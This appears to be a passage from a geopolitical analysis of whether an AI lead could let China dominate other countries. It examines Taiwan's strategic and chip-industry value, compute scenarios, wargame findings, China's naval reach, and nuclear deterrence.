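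China's record on finance is mixed. Tellis cites a 2018 report that two Chinese state banks were lending as much to developing countries as the World Bank was. Their lending has since dropped sharply, and central banks hold only about 2% of their reserves in Chinese currency. China can pay for ports and power stations, but it cannot yet finance a coalition of great powers, as Britain did in the Napoleonic wars.

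China falls furthest short on invitations from other countries. Many governments welcome its loans and factories, and a few have wanted more, such as Solomon Islands, which signed a security agreement with China in 2022. But the Western Europeans Lundestad described invited the distant United States to protect them from the nearby Soviet Union, and in Asia the nearby power is China. China would have better prospects in countries that fear the United States more, and their number could grow if the United States treated its neighbours and allies badly enough.

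### What so few cases can tell us

One success and five failed bids for regional hegemony are a weak basis for a forecast. If each bid had a one in three chance of success, and the bids were independent, five in a row would still fail about 13% of the time. A theory drawn only from modern Europe also leaves out ancient India, the ancient Middle East and the classical Maya, which Hui mentions as other systems in which one power triumphed.

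The cases are more useful for showing how each state gained or lost its position, because we can then ask which of those causes AI could change. AI could not easily give a state exhausted rivals or willing host countries. It might make distance matter less, since software can be sent overseas at no cost and unmanned weapons need fewer people and supplies than an army. It might also make conquered or dependent countries easier to control. Qin kept the territory it conquered because it could count, tax and conscript people household by household. AI surveillance of the kind Amodei fears could give a modern government similar control over a foreign population, if it could install the system and keep it running despite resistance.

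China would also have less time than earlier powers did. Qin took 135 years from its first reforms to unification, and the United States took 122 from the Monroe Doctrine to the end of the Second World War. For long periods, stronger powers ignored them or were busy elsewhere. China no longer has that advantage, so an AI lead would have to produce its effects within the few months or years before its rivals caught up.

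## Taiwan and its chip industry as a gateway

If China set out to dominate more than its own coast, it would probably start with Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people about 130 kilometres off the mainland, which Beijing claims as its territory. People who call the island a gateway to wider power make two claims. The geographic claim is that Taiwan blocks the Chinese navy's way into the open Pacific, and that its fall would weaken America's alliances in Asia. The industrial claim is that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so whoever controls the island controls the supply of AI. Erickson (2024) combines them and warns that the United States could end up as an embattled "Fortress America" in a world increasingly under Beijing's control. But the two claims need to be assessed separately, because China could take the island without gaining the chips.

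### The island as a military position

China's whole coast lies behind the first island chain. To reach deep water, Chinese ships and submarines must pass through the straits between the islands, where American and allied sensors can detect them. The Australian think tank ASPI argues in *Taiwan matters* (2026) that the chain has limited China's reach into the wider Pacific for decades, and that Taiwan would change from a barrier into a forward base if Beijing controlled it.

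Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, makes the best-known recent version of this case in *The Strategy of Denial* (2021). He argues that China's best route to dominating Asia is to pick off the members of an opposing coalition one at a time, starting with Taiwan, much as Qin did with its rivals. Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025), which disputes the island's importance, quotes him describing Taiwan as "a cork in China's ability to project military power beyond it".

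*Then What?* (Talmadge and Green, 2022) argues that controlling Taiwan would help China find and attack US naval forces. China would lose fewer submarines on the way out to sea if it based them on Taiwan, and they would get more chances to attack American ships. China could also lay hydrophones (underwater microphones) off the island's east coast, where the water is deep enough to carry the sound of distant ships. Satellites could then locate those ships precisely enough for missiles to hit them. The US Navy might have to either retreat to narrower parts of the Philippine Sea, east of Taiwan, or attack Chinese satellites when it would rather not.

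Caverley (2025), in *So What?*, uses many of the same assumptions but reaches a much smaller estimate. He divides an attack on an aircraft carrier into three steps: finding the ship's approximate location, pinpointing it well enough to aim, and hitting it with a weapon. China can already do all three from the mainland. By mid-2024 it had more than 490 satellites capable of surveillance, and Caverley assumes that it has hundreds of missiles able to hit ships 3,000 kilometres away. Bases on Taiwan would add about 300 kilometres to the zone that China could saturate with cheaper, shorter-range missiles.

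Basing submarines on Taiwan would also gain China little. In the model that both studies use, Chinese submarines operating from their present bases would get 4.7 chances to attack a carrier in a week, enough to fire 28 missiles at six per attack. American sensors would lead to the loss of about two-thirds of the submarines, which would reduce the total to fewer than ten missiles. From Taiwan, with a shorter trip and no detection at all, the submarines would get seven chances and fire 42 missiles. Caverley considers this an extreme upper limit, and calculates that 18 of China's large land-based missiles could deliver as much explosive within minutes as the extra 32 submarine missiles.

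He doubts that the hydrophones would work at all. No public source shows that China has the technology, and the US Navy learned to fool such devices during the Cold War. They would also be useful only alongside satellites that cannot find carriers unaided. Better satellites would make the hydrophones unnecessary, and hydrophones alone cannot locate a ship precisely enough to hit it.

Caverley's argument seems more convincing, at least for today's forces, and AI strengthens it. China already uses AI to identify ships and aircraft in satellite images. As that software improves, China will have less need of Taiwan as a place from which to track them.

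Talmadge and Green also consider a future in which China has a large fleet of truly quiet nuclear submarines, which it does not yet have. Basing such a fleet on Taiwan could threaten shipping to Japan and South Korea and make China's sea-based nuclear weapons more secure. Caverley replies that Chinese submarines of every kind are safer inside the island chain, because the deep, quiet water outside it suits American submarines. Even if Talmadge and Green are right, China would gain mostly in Northeast Asia and the western Pacific, and it would need much more than a base on Taiwan to coerce more distant countries such as Germany or Brazil.

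### The effect on America's alliances

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg has written that America's alliances could "wither" if it gave up Taiwan. Swaine (2025) favours ruling out American intervention but accepts that this could make allies lose confidence in Washington and tempt Beijing to go further. His concession is somewhat more credible because it weakens the case for his recommendation.

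Kavanagh and Wertheim (2025), in *The Taiwan Fixation*, agree that the loss of Taiwan would weaken American credibility and make things harder for US forces in Asia, but they argue that America's position there need not depend on the island's fate. They want Washington to help Taiwan build a workable defence of its own, assist it from a distance if war comes, and plan to keep America's position in Asia however the war ends.

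If the United States stayed out of a war over Taiwan, the damage to its alliances would probably be serious, but they could survive. The United States has defense treaties with Japan and the Philippines but not with Taiwan, so staying out would break no formal promise, though allies might still doubt the promises made to them. They would also have their own reasons to resist China. Japan is buying American cruise missiles and the Philippines has bought Indian ones, and Caverley notes that together these missiles can reach Taiwan's entire coast.

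### What TSMC makes and what it needs from abroad

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its major customers include Nvidia, Apple and AMD. According to Vision of Humanity, Taiwan has about 20% of world semiconductor production but 92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that run the calculations in AI systems. These figures are a few years old, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

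OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip, but the dependence on Taiwan extends beyond TSMC. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan.

TSMC in turn depends on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and these machines need regular servicing and spare parts. American companies supply much of the other equipment and most of the software that engineers use to design chips. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings for the finest patterns, which spoil if stored too long. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan already restrict sales of chip technology to China and could quickly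 extend those rules to captured factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

China would also need TSMC's engineers. Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, calls the way TSMC combines customers' demands, equipment, process control and packaging arguably the hardest manufacturing system in the world to copy. An occupying army could force engineers to come to work but would struggle to make them work out why a growing share of chips was failing.

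Captured factories would probably stop making advanced chips within months, and perhaps much sooner. If China had the best AI models, it could use them to replace some of the missing expertise. But it would still need the machines, parts and chemicals, and learning to make those at home could take years.

### Capture, destruction, blockade and absorption

China would gain most by capturing the factories intact and running them, but this is also the hardest outcome to achieve. Fighting could cut off their power or contaminate their clean rooms, and someone might sabotage them. The Conversation's *The microchip industry would implode if China invaded Taiwan* quotes the American congressman Seth Moulton's quip about what would happen if China invaded: "We're going to blow up TSMC".

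Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would deny their chips to everyone. According to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*, a replacement plant can cost more than $20 billion and take three to five years to build, or longer if skilled workers or equipment are scarce.

A blockade would have a similar effect while it lasted, because it would stop Taiwan from exporting chips and from importing chemicals and fuel. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. But China could lift a blockade once it had what it wanted, so it could use one to bargain. A blockade would also disrupt China's own trade. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that more than a fifth of the world's maritime trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022.

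Absorption would mean Taiwan accepting Chinese rule through negotiation or under threats short of war. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) considers whether China could take over the chip industry without invading. The factories would survive, and many of the engineers might stay. Some foreign governments might decide not to cut off TSMC because they needed its chips. If TSMC kept running, China would control a chokepoint (a stage of the supply chain that others could not soon replace) and could ration chips to American companies.

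The industrial claim is therefore strongest if China absorbs Taiwan. The main obstacle to absorption is public opinion in Taiwan, where recent surveys have found that only a small minority want unification. A long blockade, or a loss of faith in American help, might change some minds.

### How much compute the loss would cost

To illustrate how these outcomes differ with invented numbers, suppose that US-aligned states (here the United States, its treaty allies and Taiwan) hold 100 units of compute and add 100 a year, while China holds 10 and adds 10. After three years, US-aligned states have 400 units to China's 40, a ratio of 10 to 1. If they lose Taiwan and can add only 20 a year from the start, they have 160 units to China's 40, a ratio of 4 to 1.

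| What happens to Taiwan's factories | US-aligned states after three years | China after three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep supplying US-aligned states | 400 | 40 | 10 to 1 |
| They stop | 160 | 40 | 4 to 1 |
| China runs them at a quarter of their old output | 160 | 100 | 1.6 to 1 |
| China runs them at half | 160 | 160 | 1 to 1 |
| China runs them at full output | 160 | 280 | 1 to 1.75 |

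Denial, in which neither side gets Taiwan's chips, would narrow the gap but not reverse it. The ratio would stay above 2 to 1 however long denial lasted, because US-aligned states would still add twice as much as China each year. To catch up within three years, China would have to run the captured factories at half their old output from the start.

The gap in domestically made chips is probably wider than 10 to 1. According to the estimate Anthropic cites, Huawei's chips supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. If China held 4 units and added 4 a year, it would still be behind by 10 to 1 after three years without Taiwan. China also uses chips from Taiwan, including American ones it rents in overseas data centres. If it started with 10 units and the loss of Taiwan halved its own additions, the ratio would be about 6 to 1.

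Faster growth in China's own chip production would change the result more. If China added 10 units in the first year and doubled its additions each year after, it would overtake US-aligned states in the seventh year with Taiwan's factories running and in the fifth year without them.

Cutting off America's supply of Taiwanese chips would matter most if China had already caught up in compute. If both sides held 100 units of compute and added 100 a year, and the loss of Taiwan cut only America's additions to 20, China would lead by 400 to 160 after three years. China might therefore keep a compute lead by closing Taiwan's factories, though it cannot gain one just by doing so. This is relevant to the premise that other states cannot catch up in time.

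### Whose dependence is greater, and how fast Arizona can reduce it

Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's value more for Washington than for Beijing. Chinese leaders wanted the island for nationalist reasons long before modern AI, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using overseas foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao points out that such a ban would make little sense if Beijing's real aim were to seize Taiwan's factories.

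She is probably right that China's move towards self-sufficiency weakens its motive to capture TSMC's factories. But a China that had learned to do without TSMC would also lose less if the factories stopped or were destroyed.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in November 2026 that the United States cannot win the AI contest without Taiwan (Voice of America, 2026). Lin has an interest in saying so, because American dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to protect the island. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip supply chains, but has not signed its declaration (Voice of America, 2026).

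Washington is trying to reduce this dependence. TSMC has committed to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to a Commerce Department release published by NIST. The total is made up of an original $65 billion, $100 billion announced in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The money is meant to pay for 12 chipmaking and packaging facilities.

Most of TSMC's planned Arizona facilities are years away. The first plant has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 (smaller numbers denote newer generations). The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and TSMC had scheduled a fifth phase to break ground on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC would begin moving equipment into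 the third plant in September 2027 and had started preparing the site for the fourth. TSMC gave no construction or production dates for the four facilities it added when it announced its latest $100 billion investment, according to BTW Media.

TSMC is still expanding at home. 张's account of the company's October 2026 results call, *台积电法说会*, reports plans for 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because labour and water are scarce.

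If plants outside Taiwan eventually let US-aligned states add 50 units a year rather than 20 after losing the island, their lead after three years would be about 6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The claim that Taiwan's chip industry makes it a gateway to dominance therefore weakens as the Arizona plants open, but it will remain important until at least the end of the decade.

### What the war games found

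The best-known public study of an invasion is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes a wargame, run 24 times, in which China tried to land an army on Taiwan in 2026. Teams played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four weeks. The designers decided the outcomes of battles partly by analogy with past operations and partly by estimating the chance that a weapon would destroy its target (Vermilion China, *CSIS Wargame Analysis*).

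In most runs the invasion failed. Taiwanese troops slowed the Chinese on land while American and Japanese forces attacked the ships carrying reinforcements and supplies. If China could have kept landing fresh troops, Taiwan would eventually have lost. But Cancian and colleagues found that the Americans and their allies lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships in the successful defense. Taiwan's economy was ruined, and China also suffered heavy losses.

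These war games are now dated. They used forecasts of each side's forces in 2026, and most assumed that the United States would fight. Cancian and colleagues also included a scenario in which Taiwan fought alone.

CSIS has since studied a blockade in a game it ran 26 times. In the opening described in CSIS's *Report Launch*, Chinese coast guard and militia vessels begin boarding and seizing merchant ships bound for Taiwan. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) imagines a milder scenario in which dozens of Chinese coast guard ships start "routine customs inspections" outside Taiwan's main ports, and Washington would have to decide whether to risk war over them.

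The US government has expressed doubts about defending Taiwan. Its 2025 National Security Strategy says the US military cannot deter China along the first island chain without allies' help. It also says China could make the balance of forces so unfavourable "as to make defending that island impossible", in a passage quoted in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*.

Chinese military pressure has grown as well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025), a report to Congress, counts 3,075 Chinese flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2024, up from 20 in 2019. The flights wear down Taiwan's air force and could help disguise an attack, but they are weak evidence that one is coming.

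Xi has told his forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center argues in Foreign Affairs that Xi is unlikely to act that year, because the Communist Party holds its congress in the autumn and wants stability above all. She also argued, the Taipei Times (2026) reports, that American indifference might persuade China it had an opening in 2026, though China had not invaded by early December of that year.

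### Could an AI lead make an invasion or blockade succeed?

An AI lead would help an invasion most by protecting the landing fleet. If the defenders had 400 anti-ship missiles, each with a one in four chance of disabling a ship, they could expect about 100 hits. If better Chinese air defences and decoys halved that chance, the expected number would fall to 50, which might leave China enough ships to keep landing troops. AI could also help China find mobile missile launchers, coordinate large numbers of drones and disrupt Taiwan's command networks in the first days. A large enough AI lead could overturn the CSIS results, because they depend on estimates of how well weapons work.

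But Taiwan has an easier task, because a troopship is large, slow and exposed for several hours. Taiwan could be well behind in AI models and still have software good enough to guide a drone or missile to the ship. AI would matter more if China used it to produce far more drones and interceptors than the defenders could. China's manufacturing strength makes that plausible, but it would require a lead in deployment lasting years.

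China needs AI less for a blockade. According to American figures from the early 2020s cited by Caverley, China had about 370 navy ships and 200 coast guard vessels of more than 500 tons, which is plenty to start stopping merchant ships. The blockade's success would depend on how long the Taiwanese held out and whether the United States broke it. AI could affect whether the United States tried. If American commanders believed that China could find and sink any ship they sent, they might advise the president not to intervene, and the blockade might succeed without China testing its weapons.

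ChinaTalk's *War for Taiwan* warns that even a successful invasion could leave China with a hostile population. The invasion could also severely damage China's trade and finances. The losses in the war might affect the global balance of power more than who controls the island. Caverley argues that the United States could be worse off if Taiwan stayed free but much of the US Pacific fleet was sunk than if China took Taiwan and the US navy remained intact. CSIS likewise concluded that even a US victory would damage America's global position for many years. China would gain from US losses only if enough of its own navy survived to operate farther from home.

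## Projecting military force beyond the Western Pacific

To dominate distant countries by conventional force, China would need to keep ships, aircraft and troops supplied for months, thousands of kilometres from its own ports. It could be very strong around Taiwan and still lack this ability off the coast of Brazil. A country can keep enemies out of nearby seas with missiles, mines and submarines based at home. To win a war near home, it must also take or hold territory while the enemy fights back.

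Peacetime voyages are poor evidence that China can project military force beyond the Western Pacific. Two Chinese aircraft carriers operated in the Pacific near Japan in June 2025, and Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the region, pointed out that any warship can cross international waters in peacetime. The Taipei Times reported that, for him, the question was whether a navy can sustain its presence once a war starts.

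### How strength falls with distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding's 1962 book *Conflict and Defense* introduced the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a state's power shrinks with distance from home.

Suppose that country A has 100 units of strength at home and country B has 60. They are 10,000 kilometres apart, and each loses 5 units for every 1,000 kilometres its forces travel. A can bring only 50 units to B's home, so B can hold out there despite being much weaker. To win, A could build up to more than 110 units at home, improve its transport so that it loses fewer than 4 units per 1,000 kilometres, or get a base near B. If A kept 80 units at a base 2,000 kilometres from B, it would arrive with 70.

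Armed forces lose strength with distance, and much of that loss comes from the work of supplying them. The sea route from Shanghai to southern Brazil or northern Germany is about 20,000 kilometres, a month's voyage at 15 knots. Suppose a fleet at the far end needs a shipload of fuel and stores every five days, and each supply ship spends five days per trip loading and unloading. If the supplies come from China, the fleet needs 13 supply ships. If they come from a friendly port 2,000 kilometres away, it needs three.

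The usual standard for global military reach comes from the political scientist Barry Posen's *Command of the Commons* (2003). To command the commons, a state must get far more military use than anyone else out of the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet, be able to deny them to others, and be able to win if others try to deny them to it. The United States had this command in 2003, so it could move forces almost anywhere.

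Command of the commons gives a state far less than full control over what happens on land. Posen notes that weaker opponents can still compete in street and mountain fighting, in low-altitude air defence and through terrorism. The commons have also become harder to command. *Contested Commons* (2010), a study by the think tank CNAS, warned that more states were becoming able to acquire anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons. China has since used such weapons to challenge the United States in the Western Pacific, but other countries could use them against a Chinese fleet.

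### Fleets, aircraft and bases

The preface to the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, describes the first island chain as China's current military focus (Small Wars Journal, *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments*, 2025). The country is also preparing to operate farther away. According to the report, China aims to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, and its facility at Ream in Cambodia is now operational (Erickson, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, 2025).

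The figures for aircraft and supply ships below are rough public counts from the mid-2020s.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 3, and a fourth under construction | 11 |
| Nuclear-powered attack submarines | at least 9 | about 50 |
| Heavy transport aircraft and aerial tankers | perhaps 100 | more than 700 |
| Ships that resupply a fleet at sea | about a dozen | about 30 |
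| Bases abroad | 1 acknowledged, plus Ream | more than 700 |

China is building its fourth aircraft carrier quickly. In *A New Supercarrier Emerges*, Funaiole, Hart and colleagues (2026) used satellite images to find that the ship was about as far along in October 2026 as the third carrier, the Fujian, had been in May 2021. The Fujian entered service four and a half years after that, so at the same pace the new ship would be ready in about spring 2031. To have nine carriers by 2035, China would soon have to build at least two at a time.

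China's navy would also need more escorts and supply ships. *Is China building a bigger support ship* (Dominguez, 2026) describes a 271-metre vessel, one of the largest supply ships in the world, which would carry aviation fuel, weapons, spare parts and food for a carrier group. The navy clearly takes the supply problem seriously, but it will need several such ships to keep one group operating on the far side of the world.

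The gap in nuclear submarines matters more than the gap in carriers, because these submarines can stay submerged for months and sink the supply ships a distant fleet depends on. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge* counts nine Chinese attack submarines of the two main nuclear types and 46 modern conventional ones, which are better suited to waters near home. In 2023, the US Navy projected that China would have 16 nuclear attack submarines by 2040 (Erickson, *China Naval Modernization*, 2023). That may now be too low, since three large new submarine yards have recently begun production.

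China is also poor at hunting submarines. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), which is based partly on interviews with officers who have dealt directly with Chinese forces, calls this an Achilles' heel of the Chinese navy. It also concludes that China would struggle to sustain operations far from home because it has few overseas bases and limited capacity to move forces by air and sea.

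China's Djibouti base, beside the strait between the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, has supported anti-piracy patrols since 2017. *Extended Range* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2026) identifies two new communications sites there, which let China communicate with its ships across the region and probably listen to other forces. But the United States, France, Italy and Japan all have bases less than ten miles away, and in July 2026 the US Navy had more than 20 warships supporting operations against Iran. The base would therefore be very exposed in a war with the United States.

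Sweeney (2024), in *Challenges to Chinese Blue-Water Operations*, judges that both Djibouti and Ream have limited capacity and that China would need many more and better bases to support large operations across oceans. US officials say China has tried to set up a military training facility in Gabon, on Africa's Atlantic coast, according to a news report quoted by a user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site. The US government treats any Chinese base on the Atlantic as a red line and prepared an aid package for Gabon to prevent one.

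Analysts disagree about how far behind this leaves China. Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity* reports that Blair put China's maritime capabilities on a par with those of France, Japan or the United Kingdom. A reply in War on the Rocks objects that China has more than twice as many combat vessels as those three navies combined, as well as the world's largest coast guard, maritime militia and force of land-based anti-ship missiles. This is a good argument about a war near China, but the coast guard, the militia and most of the missiles would be of little use in the South Atlantic.

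### Shipyards

China's best hope of closing the gap is its industry, although most of its vast shipbuilding capacity goes into merchant ships. The retired US admiral Mark Montgomery, quoted in *What China's 'World-Class Navy' Means for the U.S. and Asia*, says that for every ship the United States builds of each type, China builds a hundred merchant ships but only two warships. It could shift some yards from merchant ships to warships, but reactors, radars and missiles would then become the bottleneck. A consultancy estimates that China also now spends more than the United States on military equipment, CBS News reports in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

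Large fleets still take a long time to build. Michael O'Hanlon notes in Brookings' *Who holds the advantage* that China has more ships than the US Navy but only half the tonnage. Tonnage is a better guide to reach than the number of ships, because large ships carry more fuel, aircraft and weapons. China launched 678,000 tons of naval ships between 2014 and 2018, according to CSIS. If the US fleet displaces about 4.5 million tons and the Chinese fleet half that, China would need nearly 17 years at that pace to match the US fleet, even if neither side retired a ship and the United States built nothing. If AI and automation tripled the pace, it would take five to six years.

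### What AI could change

The Pentagon expects China's armed forces to rely increasingly on AI, as FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) notes. A lead in AI would ease some of the difficulties of fighting far from home much more than others.

Autonomous vessels and aircraft need no cabins, food or crew rotations, and a navy can accept losing them. A drone that doesn't have to return can also strike twice as far away, because it need not keep half its fuel for the trip home. China is already ahead of the United States in large undersea drones, according to Bruce Jones, another of the Brookings contributors. But most drones have to be carried to the area where they will operate. *Second Possible Chinese UUV Mothership Appears in Guangzhou* (Luck, 2026) reports a suspected Chinese ship for launching and recovering very large underwater drones, and such a ship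 needs fuel and can be sunk. The third Brookings contributor, John Culver, expects many of the drone types that worked in Ukraine to be irrelevant to a war over Taiwan unless Chinese troops are fighting on the island in large numbers. Those drones would be much harder to use 20,000 kilometres from China than across the 130 kilometres of water to Taiwan.

AI could also improve targeting. Jones and colleagues think China would have serious trouble in wartime with targets it had not planned for, which its forces would have to identify and hit quickly. Software that combines satellite, radar and sonar data could help a lot, but China would have fewer sensors far from home, and the United States would attack its satellites. Better targeting also makes large ships more vulnerable, including Chinese ones. Peck (2026), in *US Navy should target carriers in fight with China, report says*, describes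 an American proposal to threaten China's carriers with tactics similar to those China has planned against US ships. A China that led in AI might find the enemy first, but a country with much weaker AI could also find the expensive ships China sent into its waters.

Better logistics planning would somewhat reduce the number of supply ships the fleet needs. In the earlier example, suppose AI cut the fleet's consumption by a fifth and the time for loading and unloading from five days to two. The fleet would still need ten supply ships, down from 13, because better planning wouldn't shorten the 60-day voyage out and back. The plans would also depend on accurate records, but Jones and colleagues list fabricated logistics and maintenance records among the likely effects of corruption in China's forces.

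The effect of China's lack of combat experience is harder to judge. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Xi Jinping has dismissed more than half of its three- and four-star officers since 2024, by Culver's count. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025) argues that China is far from proving it can turn its weapons into combat power. Others rate its forces more highly, and Tirk (2026) describes a wide debate on the subject in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. AI might let commanders practise in thousands of simulated wars, and once one AI pilot had learned to fight well, China could copy it into every aircraft. But the simulations would depend on Chinese programmers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave, which might be wrong.

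AI would make the largest difference if it sped up the design and manufacture of weapons, because China could then build more of everything, including tankers and supply ships. This would require China to lead in deploying AI, mainly in factories and shipyards. China would still need foreign governments' permission to use their ports. When it evacuated its citizens from Libya in 2011, its ships and aircraft could use local facilities and nobody attacked them, according to the National Defense University. But a government that feared being dragged into a war might refuse.

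### Coercing Brazil or Germany

Suppose China holds Taiwan, American forces have left Japan and South Korea, and China's neighbours do as it asks. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) warns that a geographic springboard would let China project air and naval power farther out, and cites this as a reason to treat deterring war with China as part of defending the Western Hemisphere. China could send more of its navy abroad if it no longer had to guard its own coast. But the land-based missiles, air defences and airfields that give it an advantage near Taiwan could not go with the fleet.

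If China demanded that Brazil or Germany give up something vital, such as its choice of allies, and the government refused, China could invade, blockade or bombard the country.

Invasion will remain infeasible for a long time. A common rule of thumb for occupying a hostile country is 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which means more than four million for Brazil and about 1.7 million for Germany. China has about two million active troops in all.

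For a blockade or an air campaign, China would need to keep warships nearby for months. Navies usually need about three carriers to keep one deployed, because the others are in repair or training. On a six-month deployment to Brazil or Germany, a Chinese carrier would spend about two months travelling there and back. With the nine carriers planned for 2035, China could therefore keep only about two on the scene. The United States had two carrier groups and hundreds of aircraft supporting operations against Iran in July 2026, but O'Hanlon calls its bombing there that year "strategically inconclusive". China would have no network of bases comparable to the American one to support its carriers, and the Germans could fly from their own airfields.

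American submarines would be the greatest danger to such a fleet. By sea, Brazil and Germany are less than half as far from the US Atlantic coast as they are from China, so distance would now be a disadvantage for China. China's chances would be much better if the United States had already lost many ships in Asia or decided that Brazil was not worth another war. But Washington has opposed outside powers in the Americas since the Monroe Doctrine, and Germany belongs to NATO, which includes two European nuclear powers.

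China could threaten German power stations or factories with conventionally armed missiles, without sending a ship. The DF-27 has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, according to the Pentagon figures Erickson reproduces, and Berlin is about 5,000 kilometres from China's western edge. Brazil is out of range. Such missiles are expensive, though, and Germany could repair much of the damage once China had used up its stock, so the threat might win a concession on trade but probably not on Germany's alliances. A government that saw long-range missiles coming could also mistake them for a nuclear attack.

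According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Growing Power Projection and Expeditionary Capabilities* (2020), China aimed to be able to fight a limited war overseas by about 2030 to 2035 and to deploy forces rapidly anywhere in the world by mid-century. Defeating a large country that has American help would be harder than deploying forces there. Unless AI greatly speeds up China's progress, it seems unlikely to be able to coerce Brazil by conventional force before the 2040s, and Germany would probably take longer.

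### Could mass-produced drones shorten the wait?

Someone who expects a lot from AI would reply that these dates assume crewed ships built at today's pace. Countries have built ships much faster in wartime. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, between 1941 and 1945, and China has far more shipbuilding capacity now than the United States had then. If robots did most of the construction and the ships needed no trained crews, China might build a large autonomous fleet in a few years.

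China might not need new ships. The state-owned company COSCO has 464 container ships and has called at 668 ports, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*. If 20 of these ships each carried 5,000 long-range drones, they could bring 100,000 drones within range of Brazil's coast in about a month. The drones could damage refineries, ports and power lines on a huge scale, and China wouldn't need an aircraft carrier or overseas base to launch them.

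Launching drones from merchant ships is the most plausible way for an AI lead to give China military reach beyond the Western Pacific, and it could do so well before the estimated date of the 2040s. However, the drones would be better for punishing a country than for controlling it. Russia fired tens of thousands of long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, and Ukraine kept fighting. Brazil and Germany could also build cheap interceptors at home, without having to move them across an ocean, and would not need the best AI models to guide them. China would need an advantage in numbers, and would have to sustain it by replacing the drones it used up. It could probably use merchant ships for a surprise attack only once, because other countries would then have good reason to close their ports to Chinese shipping, and China would lose much of the trade that paid for its drones.

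## Nuclear deterrence and whether AI could defeat it

Even if Chinese ships and drones could beat American forces anywhere at sea, the United States would not have to obey China, because it could still destroy China's cities with nuclear weapons. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. A nuclear first strike on a country that has it would be suicidal, and that country can refuse demands that threaten its survival, however weak its other forces are.

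Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which is stronger than on which cares more and will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. States care most about their territory and the survival of their governments, so a stronger rival can rarely make them give way on either. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow. The United States and South Korea are about a thousand times richer than North Korea and have little more leverage over it, although North Korea also has China's support and artillery within range of Seoul.

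Even a small risk of nuclear war is enough to deter China. If a Chinese demand carried a 5% risk of a war that destroyed 20 Chinese cities, the expected loss would be one city, and few gains abroad would be worth that.

### China's growing arsenal

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 (Zhang, *China's Nuclear Buildup*, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it now has about 620. The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same figure, but this is not independent confirmation because Kristensen and Korda also wrote that chapter, *World nuclear forces* (2026). In its latest annual report, the Pentagon puts the stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and says production has slowed, but it still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Air Force Times, *China's military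 buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, 2025).

American forecasts of China's warhead count have been both too low and too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes a former head of US Strategic Command who said China had outpaced every previous estimate. But Kristensen and colleagues cite a 1984 projection of more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was far too high. They think China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads and would have to produce more material to build many more than that.

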